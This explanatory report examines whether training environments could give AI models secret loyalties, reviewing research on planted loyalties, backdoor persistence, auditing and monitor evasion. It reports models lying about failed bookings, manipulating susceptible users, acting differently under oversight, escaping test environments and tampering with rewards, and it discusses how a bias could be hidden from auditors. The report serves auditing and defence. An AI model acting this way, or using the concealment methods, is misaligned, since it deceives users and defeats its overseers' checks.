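In the trained eight-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards, leakage in single-reply exchanges fell by 31 to 44 percentage points. Utility rose by up to 11 points. A separate set of tasks trained the agent to resist misleading material, such as fabricated endorsements of a financial product. The share of correct decisions on those tasks rose by up to 29 points.

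Earlier results were less encouraging about whether an agent can be both protective and useful. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested thirteen leading models in 75 situations where an agent acts for one person, its principal, while talking to another. Nine of the models mostly declined the other person's probing while still following their principal's requests. Three refused so broadly that they failed in more than half of their attempts, often by turning down harmless requests from their principal.

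Li and Shi tried three fixes, which were a prompt, training on a stronger model's behaviour, and reinforcement learning with a single score. Each reduced leaking but increased refusals, and Li and Shi argue that this trade-off is a structural limit. The results in *Loyal Agents* cast doubt on that, since leakage fell while utility rose, and its smallest trained model beat one of Li and Shi's larger models on Li and Shi's test. The disagreement is still unresolved, though, because the two projects define success differently and both rely on language models as judges.

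Li and Shi argue that assistants by default help whoever they are talking to, and they trace this tendency to the training that makes models agreeable. *Loyal Agents* used 8,161 training examples to make small models put an absent party before the one they were talking to. A secretly loyal model would have to overcome the same tendency, because its real principal is usually absent from the conversation.

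However, each task identified the absent party for those models. The principal was a tenant in one task and a different person in the next, so the scores rewarded serving whoever held that role, and no individual could benefit from the training once the task was over. The grader also contained an explicit term for protecting the principal, so a reviewer who read it would know exactly what it rewarded and who gained.

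### Different treatment for different people

A secretly loyal model has to recognise when its principal's interests are at stake and behave normally otherwise. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model could learn this kind of selectivity without anyone specifying the rule.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played these users and gave each conversation the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The training method reinforced well-received replies, discouraged badly received ones, and repeated the cycle with the updated model. The four settings included talking through personal problems and booking travel.

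Some of the results were crude. In the booking setting, the reservation tool returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error but couldn't see it themselves, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

The more relevant result comes from the conversations about personal problems, where the researchers split the users into a majority who rewarded sensible advice and a minority who rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, such as returning to drugs. The two groups had different background descriptions. Even when the minority made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while still giving everybody else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not say outright that the minority were gullible.

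Two per cent of the levels helped the game agent unlearn a bad goal, and 2 per cent of the users were enough to teach this model a bad habit. In each case, only that small share of the training rewarded a particular behaviour. The users' backgrounds also gave the model a cue, so it could exploit the minority without losing any reward from the majority. A large amount of honest training may therefore not override a little biased training. If the biased tasks have a recognisable feature, such as a company's name, the model can learn to be biased on those tasks and honest on the rest.

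Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change, even when every user was susceptible. When only 2 per cent of users were, the model scored no differently from the original. Other language models judging the conversations could spot blatant cases but sometimes missed subtler ones. They also had to be shown conversations like those in training, which an outside tester might not have.

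Williams and colleagues also tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations during training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about completed reservations, but the trained model then learned to get approval by talking users out of travelling, with remarks about the weather at the destination.

These results call for caution because the feedback came from simulated people, and Williams and colleagues concede that this feedback is not realistic in every setting. Most conversations lasted only one or two turns, and longer ones made the training unstable. However, similar behaviour appeared in larger models from another family, up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small model.

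The larger gap is that the model wasn't advancing the interests of a company, a politician or anyone else. It treated susceptible users badly because their approval counted in training. Evidence of loyalty would require a suite in which the cue was a particular party's involvement and the rewarded behaviour helped that party.

### Audiences that choose a winner

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), somebody does benefit when the model succeeds. El and Zou had models write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories. In each round, two messages competed for the approval of twenty simulated people, and the model trained on the winner. In one version, it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of the two messages. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

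The trained models usually won more often and misled more often. For sales and elections, however, the abstract pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another. The results below all come from the version that used the audience's comments, and each row covers a single model. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the same model before training, minus the 50 per cent expected by chance.

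| Setting and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Most of the increases are modest in absolute terms. The near-tripling for Qwen on social media, the most dramatic figure in the abstract, is a rise of about three messages in a hundred. Llama's posts became more accurate in the same setting. In sales, Qwen misled slightly more often but made hardly any more sales, so the link between winning and misleading is weaker than the title suggests. Still, misbehaviour of some kind increased in nine of El and Zou's ten comparisons.

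The trained Llama's gains in sales also carried over to real people, who preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. Training on simulated people can therefore give a model skills that work on real people.

The models wrote for a different product or candidate each time, so exaggerating on a client's behalf isn't a sign of loyalty to any one of them. The models may have learned to promote whichever client they were given, or just to write what this audience liked. El and Zou looked for populist rhetoric and false claims, but none of their measures would have shown whether the trained models had come to favour one party or brand over another.

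That would have been worth measuring, because one language model, GPT-4o-mini, played all twenty people, so the audience was less varied than it looks. If the model is biased towards certain brands or politicians, as Parikh's work on brand recommendations makes plausible, the bias could affect every vote and, through the votes, the trained model. Different names and biographies would not necessarily remove it.

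### How far the lessons spread

A bias learned from scored tasks would be of little use unless it carried over to other tasks, and the evidence suggests that what models learn from scored tasks often does. Williams and colleagues divided their four settings into 28 narrower ones and found that harmful behaviours consistently carried over between the narrower settings, and often between the four main ones. Benign training carried over too in *IH-Challenge*, where practice on passwords and formatting rules made a model better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool results. Its score on OpenAI's internal test of this rose from 0.44 to 1.00.

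The new tasks probably still contained the cues that both kinds of lesson depended on. Instructions still came from a system message or a tool, and users still had an obvious wish that the model could satisfy. A lesson about supplier A would depend on the model recognising A. It might carry over easily from chairs to desk lamps if A's name was on the invoice, but fail if A was trading through a subsidiary. These experiments can't settle that, because in none of them was a particular party what the tasks had in common.

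*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker can implant hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition by altering less than 2 per cent of the data in training with automatically checked answers. The hidden behaviour in this study was a loss of safety restraints, which favoured no one in particular.

No published experiment appears to show a model acquiring a loyalty to a named outside party from reinforcement-learning environments alone. Lamerton and Roger created a model with a hidden loyalty to a specific politician, but it learned that loyalty by imitating written examples.

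## Would such a loyalty be specific, lasting and hidden?

A model that gives supplier A the benefit of the doubt has only learned a fairly mild habit. To be useful to someone who wanted a secretly loyal agent, the habit would have to favour A rather than suppliers in general, survive later training, and go unnoticed by the people who test the model. Almost all the evidence on these properties comes from hidden behaviours that researchers planted by means other than scored tasks, and some of it applies to scored tasks better than the rest.

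### Loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger trained three versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to serve one politician, whom they do not name. They designed the loyalty to be narrow. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in the politician's favour, the models would encourage the user, even towards violence or sabotage. With anyone else, they would behave as ordinary assistants.

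They trained the model to imitate 60,237 invented conversations, a method called supervised fine-tuning. In some conversations, the model encouraged an extremist. In others it refused, either because the user wasn't extreme or because the extremism would have helped a different politician.

The loyalty then appeared in about 70 per cent of the test conversations that met the conditions, at all three sizes. When the user wanted to help a different politician, the loyalty stayed dormant in 99 to 100 per cent of conversations, a measure called principal selectivity. A language model judged whether the loyalty appeared. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 45. The other five were false positives, so the true activation rate is probably a little under 70 per cent.

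The refusals mattered. A seven-billion-parameter model trained without them had a principal selectivity of only 81 per cent, or perhaps 87 after allowing for the judge's mistakes. It encouraged extremism in 9 of 17 conversations about one other politician but in none of 11 about another, and it misfired most on politicians who resembled its principal. It also misfired in 39 of 100 conversations with users whose extremism was directed against the principal, where its encouragement worked against the person it was meant to serve. The model seems to have learned to encourage extreme talk about its principal and similar people, regardless of who stood to gain.

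### What carries over to scored tasks

An environment suite mixes A's disputes with those of other suppliers. The refusals make a lean towards A specific, but these unplanned contrasts often wouldn't. By the formula for the hundred disputes, leaning towards a supplier that wins exactly half its disputes gains nothing. If every supplier except A wins exactly half, a model that sides with all suppliers will score as well as one that sides only with A.

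The score favours the specific lesson only if the other suppliers lose more often than they win. If they win 30 per cent of their disputes, for example, a model that sides with them whenever it has to guess scores 0.2 less on average than one that guesses evenly, so training discourages siding with them. A's record would then stand out more against theirs, making it easier to notice for an auditor who counts each supplier's wins.

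Scored training can also reinforce only what the model already tries, whereas a written example can show it a reply it would never have produced. If a safety-trained model encouraged an extremist once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 625 groups of sixteen attempts would contain an instance, and the other groups could not reinforce it. Scored tasks therefore look like a poor way to create the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger created, at least without earlier training to start the behaviour. They suit small favours much better, because a model that writes thousands of purchase orders will pick A in many of them by chance.

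The favour can also depend on a condition. Guo and colleagues used automatically checked answers to plant a backdoor that appeared only under a condition they chose. But that condition was a fixed signal, which is easier to learn than how to judge whether a situation would benefit someone.

Training on scores can change a loyalty that a model already has. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two more rounds of training on Lamerton and Roger's smallest model, intended to make its ways of helping the politician more varied. One round used imitation and the other used a judge model's scores. The variety increased in each round, and after the scored round the model also undermined opponents' credibility, which it hadn't done before.

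The loyalty stayed fairly specific. Principal selectivity was 74 per cent at the start, 95 per cent after the imitation round and 92 per cent after the scored round. The same starting model scored 99 per cent in Lamerton and Roger's own tests, so part of the apparent gain may come from the change of test. As the post notes, this is thin evidence because it rests on one small model, one principal and a language model that judged nearly everything. The model was also already loyal when the experiment began. It still needed an extremist to trigger the loyalty, which made that loyalty much narrower than that of a model that looks for opportunities everywhere. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists whether current methods can produce the broader kinds as an open question.

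### Would later training erase it?

Banerjee argues that a planted loyalty has to resist change. If an attacker acts in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the three months of legitimate training that follow might undo the work. The attacker would therefore have to teach the model to protect its loyalty, for instance by feigning ordinary behaviour whenever it suspects that someone is trying to train the loyalty out. Acting at the end of training would avoid the problem, but developers keep updating their models after release, so the attacker can't be sure which round of training will be the last.

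How much protection a loyalty needs depends on how strongly later training works against it. The best-known evidence suggests that hidden behaviours can survive even training meant to remove them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes how Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and then tried to remove them with standard safety training, including adversarial training, which uses inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The backdoors survived, and the adversarial training taught the models to hide the behaviour better. The 2026 paper treats this as a lower bound on the difficulty of removing deception, since researchers are unlikely to do better against a deception they don't know about.

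That now looks too pessimistic as a general rule, because ordinary training with no safety purpose can greatly weaken a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in each of three coding models. It made the models leak credentials when a certain marker appeared. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first to imitate successful coding work and then with reinforcement learning on 1,600 scored tasks. The table gives the share of test cases containing the marker in which the backdoor worked.

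| Model size (parameters) | Before further training | After imitation | After scored tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

The imitation stage removed most of the backdoor, although it wasn't designed to. The scored stage didn't remove the rest. A likely reason is that honest tasks don't contain the marker, so no attempt includes a leak that a low score could discourage. But the tasks in the imitation stage didn't contain the marker either, so this can't be the whole explanation. The scored stage was also much shorter, at 150 steps compared with 3,000 updates, and a longer one might have removed more of the backdoor. In a second test, which placed the marker earlier, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during the scored stage. Zhan and colleagues say they don't know what caused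 such increases or whether they would recur.

The largest model is also a poor example of a hidden threat, because a customer would notice how much worse it had become at coding. It solved 33.7 per cent of a standard set of coding problems before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor, and 6.7 per cent afterwards.

Other results vary with the method. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that kept working at high rates after further fine-tuning on other data. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), Cui, Han and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors faded, while one designed to last kept over 99 per cent of its effect. Zhan and colleagues also prepared a backdoor to last, and their seven-billion-parameter model then leaked in 76 per cent of cases after both stages. But their attacker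 controls the whole model before handing it over, whereas someone who only supplies training tasks does not.

A preference for supplier A differs from all these backdoors because A is a real company with ordinary business, so its name may turn up in later training. Any honest conflict task in which the model sometimes rules against A would weaken the preference. A loyalty triggered by a rarer condition would be less likely to be corrected, but also less useful to its principal. No one appears to have measured these effects, and Lamerton and Roger report no test of whether their loyalty survives further training.

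A loyalty that comes from environments might not need to last, because if a developer trains its next model on the same biased suite, that model can pick up the habit again. Barber and Denain describe suppliers who sell the same tasks to several developers, so the habit could also appear in rival models. An attacker in that position could skip Banerjee's difficult second step, but the evidence would remain in the suite for as long as it was in use.

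### Would testers notice?

Lamerton and Roger let auditors question their models at five levels of prior knowledge. At each level they used five techniques, such as asking the model directly whom it served or writing the opening of its answer for it, and collected 150 replies per model. They then checked by hand every reply that a judge model had flagged. Each percentage is the share of replies that revealed the loyalty.

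| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. Level 2, plus the activating condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. Level 2, plus the principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. Both the principal and the condition | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Knowing the principal helped more than knowing the condition. The test found nothing in the untrained models at any level, but another test gave less clear results. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a program in which an AI agent holds conversations with the model under audit. Petri couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from the untrained ones at the first four levels. At the fifth, human readers saw loyal behaviour in 40, 50 and 40 per cent of conversations with the three loyal models, in order of size. They also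 saw it in 70 per cent of conversations with the smallest untrained model, which apparently gave bad advice to extremists even without a loyalty. An auditor has to compare how a model treats the principal with how it treats other people to distinguish loyalty from a general tendency to give such advice.

Testers found so little partly because the loyalty was fragile. It appeared reliably in conversations like the training conversations and less reliably elsewhere. In three further models, where ordinary conversations diluted the training data, Petri's auditing triggered the behaviour in only 3 of 300 conversations. If a loyalty fails to appear for an auditor who knows exactly what to look for, it may often fail to appear for its principal too.

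A behaviour can stay hidden without the model lying, either because its condition rarely arises or because the model has no access to its own habit. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tested the second possibility on models with five types of backdoor. When asked to work out what triggered their own behaviour, the models at first gave no answers that worked. After reinforcement learning on this exercise, their average rewards rose to between 0.7 and 0.9, so they could often suggest inputs that triggered the behaviour. A model that had learned from scored tasks to side with A might likewise deny doing so without lying.

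Active concealment is a further skill, and a grader that rewards only favouritism does not train it. In the desk-lamp task, ordering from A earned the mark whatever the model told the secretary. Training on such tasks should produce a model that prefers A openly. A tester who asked it to buy lamps forty times, with the suppliers listed in random order, would see it choose A nearly every time. Open favouritism is probably the most likely outcome of a crudely biased suite, and ordinary testing would reveal it.

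Graders can teach concealment by accident, however. Suppose a rubric takes marks off when the model writes "I generally prefer A" but not when it orders from A without justification. The best-scoring attempts would then be those that order from A without saying why. The designer meant to discourage bias, but the rubric would only discourage the model from admitting it. Something similar happened in experiments by Williams and colleagues, where filtering out lies about completed bookings left a model that talked users out of travelling instead.

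*Training Natural Schemers* (2026) gives a more direct reason for concern. It reports reinforcement learning in three environments that did not reward scheming, and measures the "oversight flip", or how much a model's actions depend on whether someone is overseeing it. Averaged over four training runs, the flip rose from 0.10 to 0.95 in a sales environment, from 0.01 to 0.61 in *typecheck* and from 0.18 to 0.43 in *sandbag*. Individual runs varied a lot. One *typecheck* run that ended early reached only 0.02, and in some runs the flip peaked and then shrank.

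So scored tasks can make a model behave better under observation even when the scoring doesn't reward this. A model that favoured A only when it thought nobody was checking would pass the desk-lamp test. But anyone who read the written reasoning of the models in that study could have seen their motive. After training, at most 1 per cent of their behaviour broke the policy without a stated reason, down from between 8 and 26 per cent before. A model under pressure to hide its motive might stop writing it down, however.

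Researchers who want a model to keep a secret usually train it to do so separately. In *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with 14 hidden behaviours that include secret geopolitical loyalties, extra adversarial training made the models confess less often when prompted. The experiment in *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* rewarded concealment directly. Even so, detection at the fourth level of auditor knowledge rose from 10 to 19 per cent, perhaps because the model had more ways of helping the politician, any of which could give it away. An attacker using environments would need graders that penalise candour about A, which would be hard to explain in a suite of office tasks.

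### Does a broader loyalty leave more evidence?

A model with a fixed-trigger backdoor only has to link one chosen signal to one chosen act. Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a general loyalty demands much more. The model has to know who its principal is and what would help them, judge whether it has an opportunity to act and whether acting is worth the risk, and then choose an action.

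Some methods of finding backdoors would fail against such a model. They search for a small change to the input that reliably flips the output, and a loyal model that uses its own judgement may have no such trigger. But the auditor has a finite list of possible beneficiaries to check, because only so many people, companies and states are worth serving. Kwon also expects a loyal model to consider opportunities that it doesn't take, which might leave traces in its reasoning.

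Working through the list takes many conversations, though. Lamerton and Roger's fifth-level audits used twenty for each model. At that rate, testing every pairing of 25 candidate principals with 40 possible conditions would take 20,000 conversations, and an auditor who left the right principal or condition off the list would still find nothing.

Kwon's most hopeful argument is that if training a general loyalty takes far more malicious data than planting a simple backdoor, an auditor has far more chances to find some of that data. He cites Souly and colleagues (2025), who planted simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters with as few as 250 malicious documents.

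Lamerton and Roger's comparison also suggests that a loyalty takes more examples to train than a simple backdoor. They trained a backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed reply under the same conditions as the loyalty, and it worked every time after 896 examples. The loyalty worked 70 per cent of the time after training on the whole file of about 60,000 conversations. The true gap may be smaller, since many of those conversations were refusals that made the loyalty specific, and Lamerton and Roger didn't test whether a smaller file would work.

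They also tested whether an AI monitor could spot the planted conversations. They mixed them into ordinary chat in three proportions and had a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate a hundred random conversations from each mixture on a five-point scale of concern.

| Planted share of the data | Loyalty's activation rate | Top-rated conversations that were planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
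| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

A random sample of 100 would contain about twelve, six and three planted conversations respectively, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of those. Lamerton and Roger reply that a single flag is enough to start an investigation. That is fair, but at the lowest share the investigator would have had two false alarms and one real find. Dilution didn't obviously weaken the loyalty. But training showed each of the three models the planted material about 48,000 times, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could succeed with less of it.

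The planted conversations are unusually easy to recognise because they also urged political violence. An order for desk lamps would not be rated as concerning. Kwon doubts that filtering by content is enough, since a fondness for a particular country has passed from one model to another through data with every explicit reference to it removed. He points out that this was a sentiment, which is very different from a strategy. Models have also sometimes acquired surprisingly broad goals from little data. He claims only that a loyalty probably takes more data than a backdoor, and the amount has yet to be measured.

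A commenter on Kwon's essay thinks the amount of training needed could be small, because a large language model already knows who the Chinese Communist Party are, what they want, and how a person secretly working for them would behave. On this view, training would only need to connect some cue with that character. Kwon agrees that models have this knowledge, but replies that knowing how a loyal agent behaves is different from being disposed to act like one in every kind of work and without a prompt. Lamerton and Roger's results give him some support, because their models presumably knew enough about the politician and still often failed to act outside familiar conversations. However, a 32-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and the commenter's argument gets stronger as models learn more.

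Kwon's argument needs some adjusting for scored tasks. More tasks give an auditor more chances to catch a bad one only if some are bad, and in the hundred disputes every task was sound. But the pattern across tasks grows with their number. If a lean took thousands of disputes to teach, A would do better than its competitors in thousands of verdicts. For comparison, Zarov and colleagues trained on only about 30,500 tasks in total. An auditor needs both the tasks and the scores to see that pattern. Kwon is fairly optimistic about defenders who can inspect all the training data and much less so about those who can examine only the finished model, and he thinks most leading AI companies are closer to the second position.

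## Who could bias the environments, and could it happen by accident?

Most people who help make an environment suite control only one part of it. A supplier writes tasks without knowing what else the model will train on, and an engineer who decides how often training uses each task may never read the tasks themselves. These limits affect how much damage any of them could do on purpose and how far an honest mistake would spread.

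A hostile state doesn't need separate treatment here, because it would have to act through one of the parties below.

### Suppliers and product companies

An outside supplier can change almost anything in the tasks it sells, including the scenario, the simulated user and the grader, but it knows much less about how customers use them. One founder told Barber and Denain it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers use the environments for reinforcement learning and how much to collect good attempts for a model to imitate.

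Environments are used mainly for reinforcement learning, but their other uses matter for loyalty too. If a biased grader selects the attempts that a model later imitates, those examples will also carry the bias. Some developers also ask suppliers for benchmarks. If the same biased grader scores both the training and the test, a model that has learned the bias will do well on the test. A developer can avoid this by buying its test tasks from a different firm.

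A supplier's influence over how the model treats A depends on its share of the tasks that involve A, which can be large even if its share of the suite is tiny. Suppose one supplier writes a share *p* of A's disputes and puts A in the right in 90 per cent of them, while in everyone else's tasks A wins half. Overall, A is in the right in a share 0.5 + 0.4*p* of its disputes. By the earlier formula, leaning towards A then gains a model

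(1 − *c*) × 0.4*p*

where *c* is again the share of attempts in which it finds the decisive document. With *c* = 0.25, the gain is 0.30 if the supplier writes all of A's disputes and 0.075 if it writes a quarter of them. This assumes that the model can't tell one supplier's tasks from another's. If it can, it may learn to lean towards A only in tasks that look like the biased ones. An auditor should therefore pay special attention to any company that appears in only one supplier's tasks, since nobody else's work dilutes them or provides a comparison.

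Suppliers may not know their own tasks very well either. A researcher at one of the newer AI developers told Barber and Denain that it is hard to manage the contractors who write tasks and to be sure they aren't just using language models. One founder said that domain knowledge and skill at prompting matter more than training in machine learning. That means more people could write a biased task. It also makes accidental bias likely, because someone who knows enough about furniture claims to write a realistic dispute has probably worked for a furniture supplier or dealer. Suppliers could ask writers to declare these ties, and have someone without such ties solve the task before seeing the official answer.

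Product companies have a narrower role but a more obvious interest. Barber and Denain list partnerships such as Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and think these companies probably often at least collaborate on building environments or tasks. Such a company could influence how the environment's copy of its software behaves and what counts as using it correctly. It presumably can't see the tasks built around its competitors' products.

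When a company writes training tasks, the ones it leaves out may matter more than the ones it includes. A payments company, for example, has little reason to write a task in which the right answer is to close the customer's account and move to a cheaper rival. An auditor wouldn't find that omission by reading the tasks one by one, and would need to compare them with a list of what customers ask for.

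### People inside the developer

Staff who write graders can have a large effect with a small edit, because a single rubric may score thousands of tasks. But a colleague can easily check a rubric by running the same attempts through it with the parties' names swapped and seeing whether the scores change.

The people who set the task distribution could have just as much effect without changing a task or a grader. Suppose A is in the right in half of the hundred disputes, but training uses each of those fifty tasks nine times as often as each of the others. A is then in the right in 90 per cent of the disputes the model sees. A reviewer who read only the tasks would miss this imbalance, so they would also need to count how often training used each one.

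Automatic task selection can also shift the balance, without anyone thinking about A. Suppose a model finds the decisive document in a quarter of its attempts and otherwise sides with A four times in five. It passes 85 per cent of the time when A is in the right and 40 per cent when A is in the wrong. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would retire tasks at a pass rate of about 70 per cent. That rule would first remove the disputes A should win, and the remaining ones would train the model out of its lean. Once the lean is nearly total, as with the thirty-six-chair dispute, dropping tasks that look too hard can instead remove the disputes A should lose and so preserve the lean.

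An executive could bias the environments without editing anything, because executives choose suppliers, approve partnerships and decide which warnings are serious enough to delay a training run. They can't fully control whether the staff who carry out an improper order object to it or report it. Kwon and colleagues recommend "zero-trust" governance of access to the training pipeline, and explicitly include executives. Zero trust is a computer security principle under which nobody gets access just because of their rank or because they are already inside the network. A chief executive could still ask for a change to a grader, but someone else would have to authorise it, and the request would leave a record.

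That seems right, but the person who authorises the change usually works for the chief executive, so the rule depends on that person being able to refuse without losing their job.

### Tasks written by AI

An AI system that writes tasks can change as much about them as a human supplier can, and it may write far more of them. In DeepSeek's pipeline, agents design, attempt, inspect and repair coding tasks, which leaves little for a person to read. The model that writes the tasks doesn't decide how often training uses them. If it favours A, it may not be able to report this when asked.

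Human writers have different employers and grudges, so their biases partly cancel, but a single model that writes ten thousand disputes repeats the same biases throughout. If it tends to portray well-known companies as honest and unfamiliar ones as careless, the whole suite will favor well-known companies, even though no person chose this and no single task looks wrong. An inspecting agent built on the same model may share the bias and so miss it. Using an unrelated model for the inspection would help, as would assigning the companies' names at random after the model has written the dispute.

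An attacker could also target the models used to monitor other models. Kwon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens other models' inputs and outputs. They conclude that defenders may need monitors from an independent source. A developer that uses its own latest model to write tasks, grade attempts and review the results lacks that independence.

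### Defects that nobody planned

Defective environments are common even at well-funded developers. The fullest public account is *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and in April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration. In a suite of 1,827 environments, the number used to train DeepSeek-V3.2 for general agent work, the same rate would mean more than 180 faulty ones, so a deliberately biased grader would be one fault among many accidental ones.

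One of the faults is the closest recorded case of environments accidentally teaching a model to address someone who isn't there. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic attributes this to other environments whose prompts did mention one. A secret loyalty learned from environments would need to carry over in the same way, from the tasks that taught it to tasks where the favored party is absent. But "the reviewer" was a role, not a person or a company, and the model was apparently trying to raise its own score, not to help anyone. Anthropic caught the behavior because the notes were in plain view.

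Accidents can also encourage concealment. Anthropic found that in a fraction of its training runs it had mistakenly trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasons. Anthropic traced the problem to several misconfigurations in its training software.

Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 of its own real environments that models had exploited in earlier runs or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, didn't misbehave to the same degree.

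This is good evidence that unintended flaws can change a model's behaviour well beyond the tasks that contain them. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary training run, because someone gathered the 80 bad environments together, whereas a normal suite mixes bad environments with sound ones. It is not evidence about favouritism, because the environments' common lesson was to put a high score above the rules. Faults could accidentally make a model favour A only if they consistently benefited A, which random mistakes rarely do. Faults with a shared cause, such as one judge model or one supplier's template, could do so.

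### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that when they asked for its opinion on contested subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said about them before answering. xAI called the behaviour unintended. It said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion of its own, but that xAI had made it, so it looked for the company's or Musk's views in order to match them. xAI changed the model's instructions to discourage this.

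Kwon and colleagues use the case to illustrate what undisclosed deference to one person might look like in a product, whether or not anyone intended it. It is a good illustration, but it provides little evidence about environments. If xAI's explanation is correct, the behaviour required only that the model could identify its maker and had a general habit of looking things up, so no task had to favour Musk. Scored tasks might have strengthened the habit of searching before answering, but nobody outside xAI has shown whether they did. xAI responded by changing the instructions, which doesn't show where the habit came from, because instructions can suppress a habit whatever caused it.

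Testers could have learned more from an identity swap, in which they told the model that a different company had made it. If it had then searched for that company's chief executive, it would have been deferring to whichever company it took to be its maker. If it had still searched for Musk, the preference would have been for him personally, which is much closer to a loyalty. Even then, the preference would have been poorly hidden, because anyone who opened the model's visible reasoning could read the searches.

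### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

The other well-known case is harder to interpret. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, wrote less secure code when the request mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. About 19 per cent of its programs contained serious vulnerabilities when the request mentioned no such subject, compared with 27.2 per cent when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused about 45 per cent of the time when the client was connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

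One explanation is that somebody deliberately trained the model to write bad code for the Party's opponents, but CrowdStrike thought this unlikely. It suggested that DeepSeek had trained the model to comply with Chinese rules on political content, and that the model had come to associate words such as "Tibet" with something negative, which then affected unrelated work. That would be a case of emergent misalignment. A more mundane possibility is that unusual details of any kind in a request may worsen the model's code. Comparing the effects of sensitive details with those of equally unusual harmless ones would test this.

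None of these explanations requires a biased environment. Training on political content would readily explain the refusals, but that training could have used written examples, human ratings, scored tasks or all three, and we can't tell which from the finished model's behaviour. An auditor with access to DeepSeek's suite could look for tasks that mention Tibet and check how the graders scored them. Finding none would make the environments a less likely cause but wouldn't rule them out, because Parikh found that brand preferences shifted even when the training data hardly ever mentioned the brands.

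It is also unclear who would benefit. Harming a Tibetan client is different from advancing the Chinese state's interests, and a rise of about eight percentage points in ordinary coding errors would be an unreliable means of sabotage. Still, the case shows why auditors should measure the quality of a model's work as well as its opinions, since someone who asked DeepSeek-R1 only about politics would have seen its refusals but not the worse code.

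### Telling a plan from a mistake

The intent requirement in Forethought's definition also helps make sense of the secrecy requirement, because a developer can't disclose a bias it doesn't know about. Without the intent requirement, every model that recommends one brand too often would count as secretly loyal to the manufacturer, even if the manufacturer had never heard of the model.

Training responds only to scores, so a faulty grader changes the model's weights in the same way whether a careless engineer or a malicious one wrote it. An auditor also sees the same tasks and scores in both cases, so they can't tell from these whether the fault was deliberate.

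A pattern across many tasks helps a little in telling deliberate bias from accident. Suppose an auditor finds twenty faulty graders in disputes between A and a competitor, and fifteen of the faults favour A. If each fault were equally likely to favour either side, fifteen or more would favour A about 2 per cent of the time. Pure chance is then a poor explanation, but the pattern could easily still be accidental, because an engineer may have copied the same bad template fifteen times, or a judge model that tends to favour A may have scored all the disputes.

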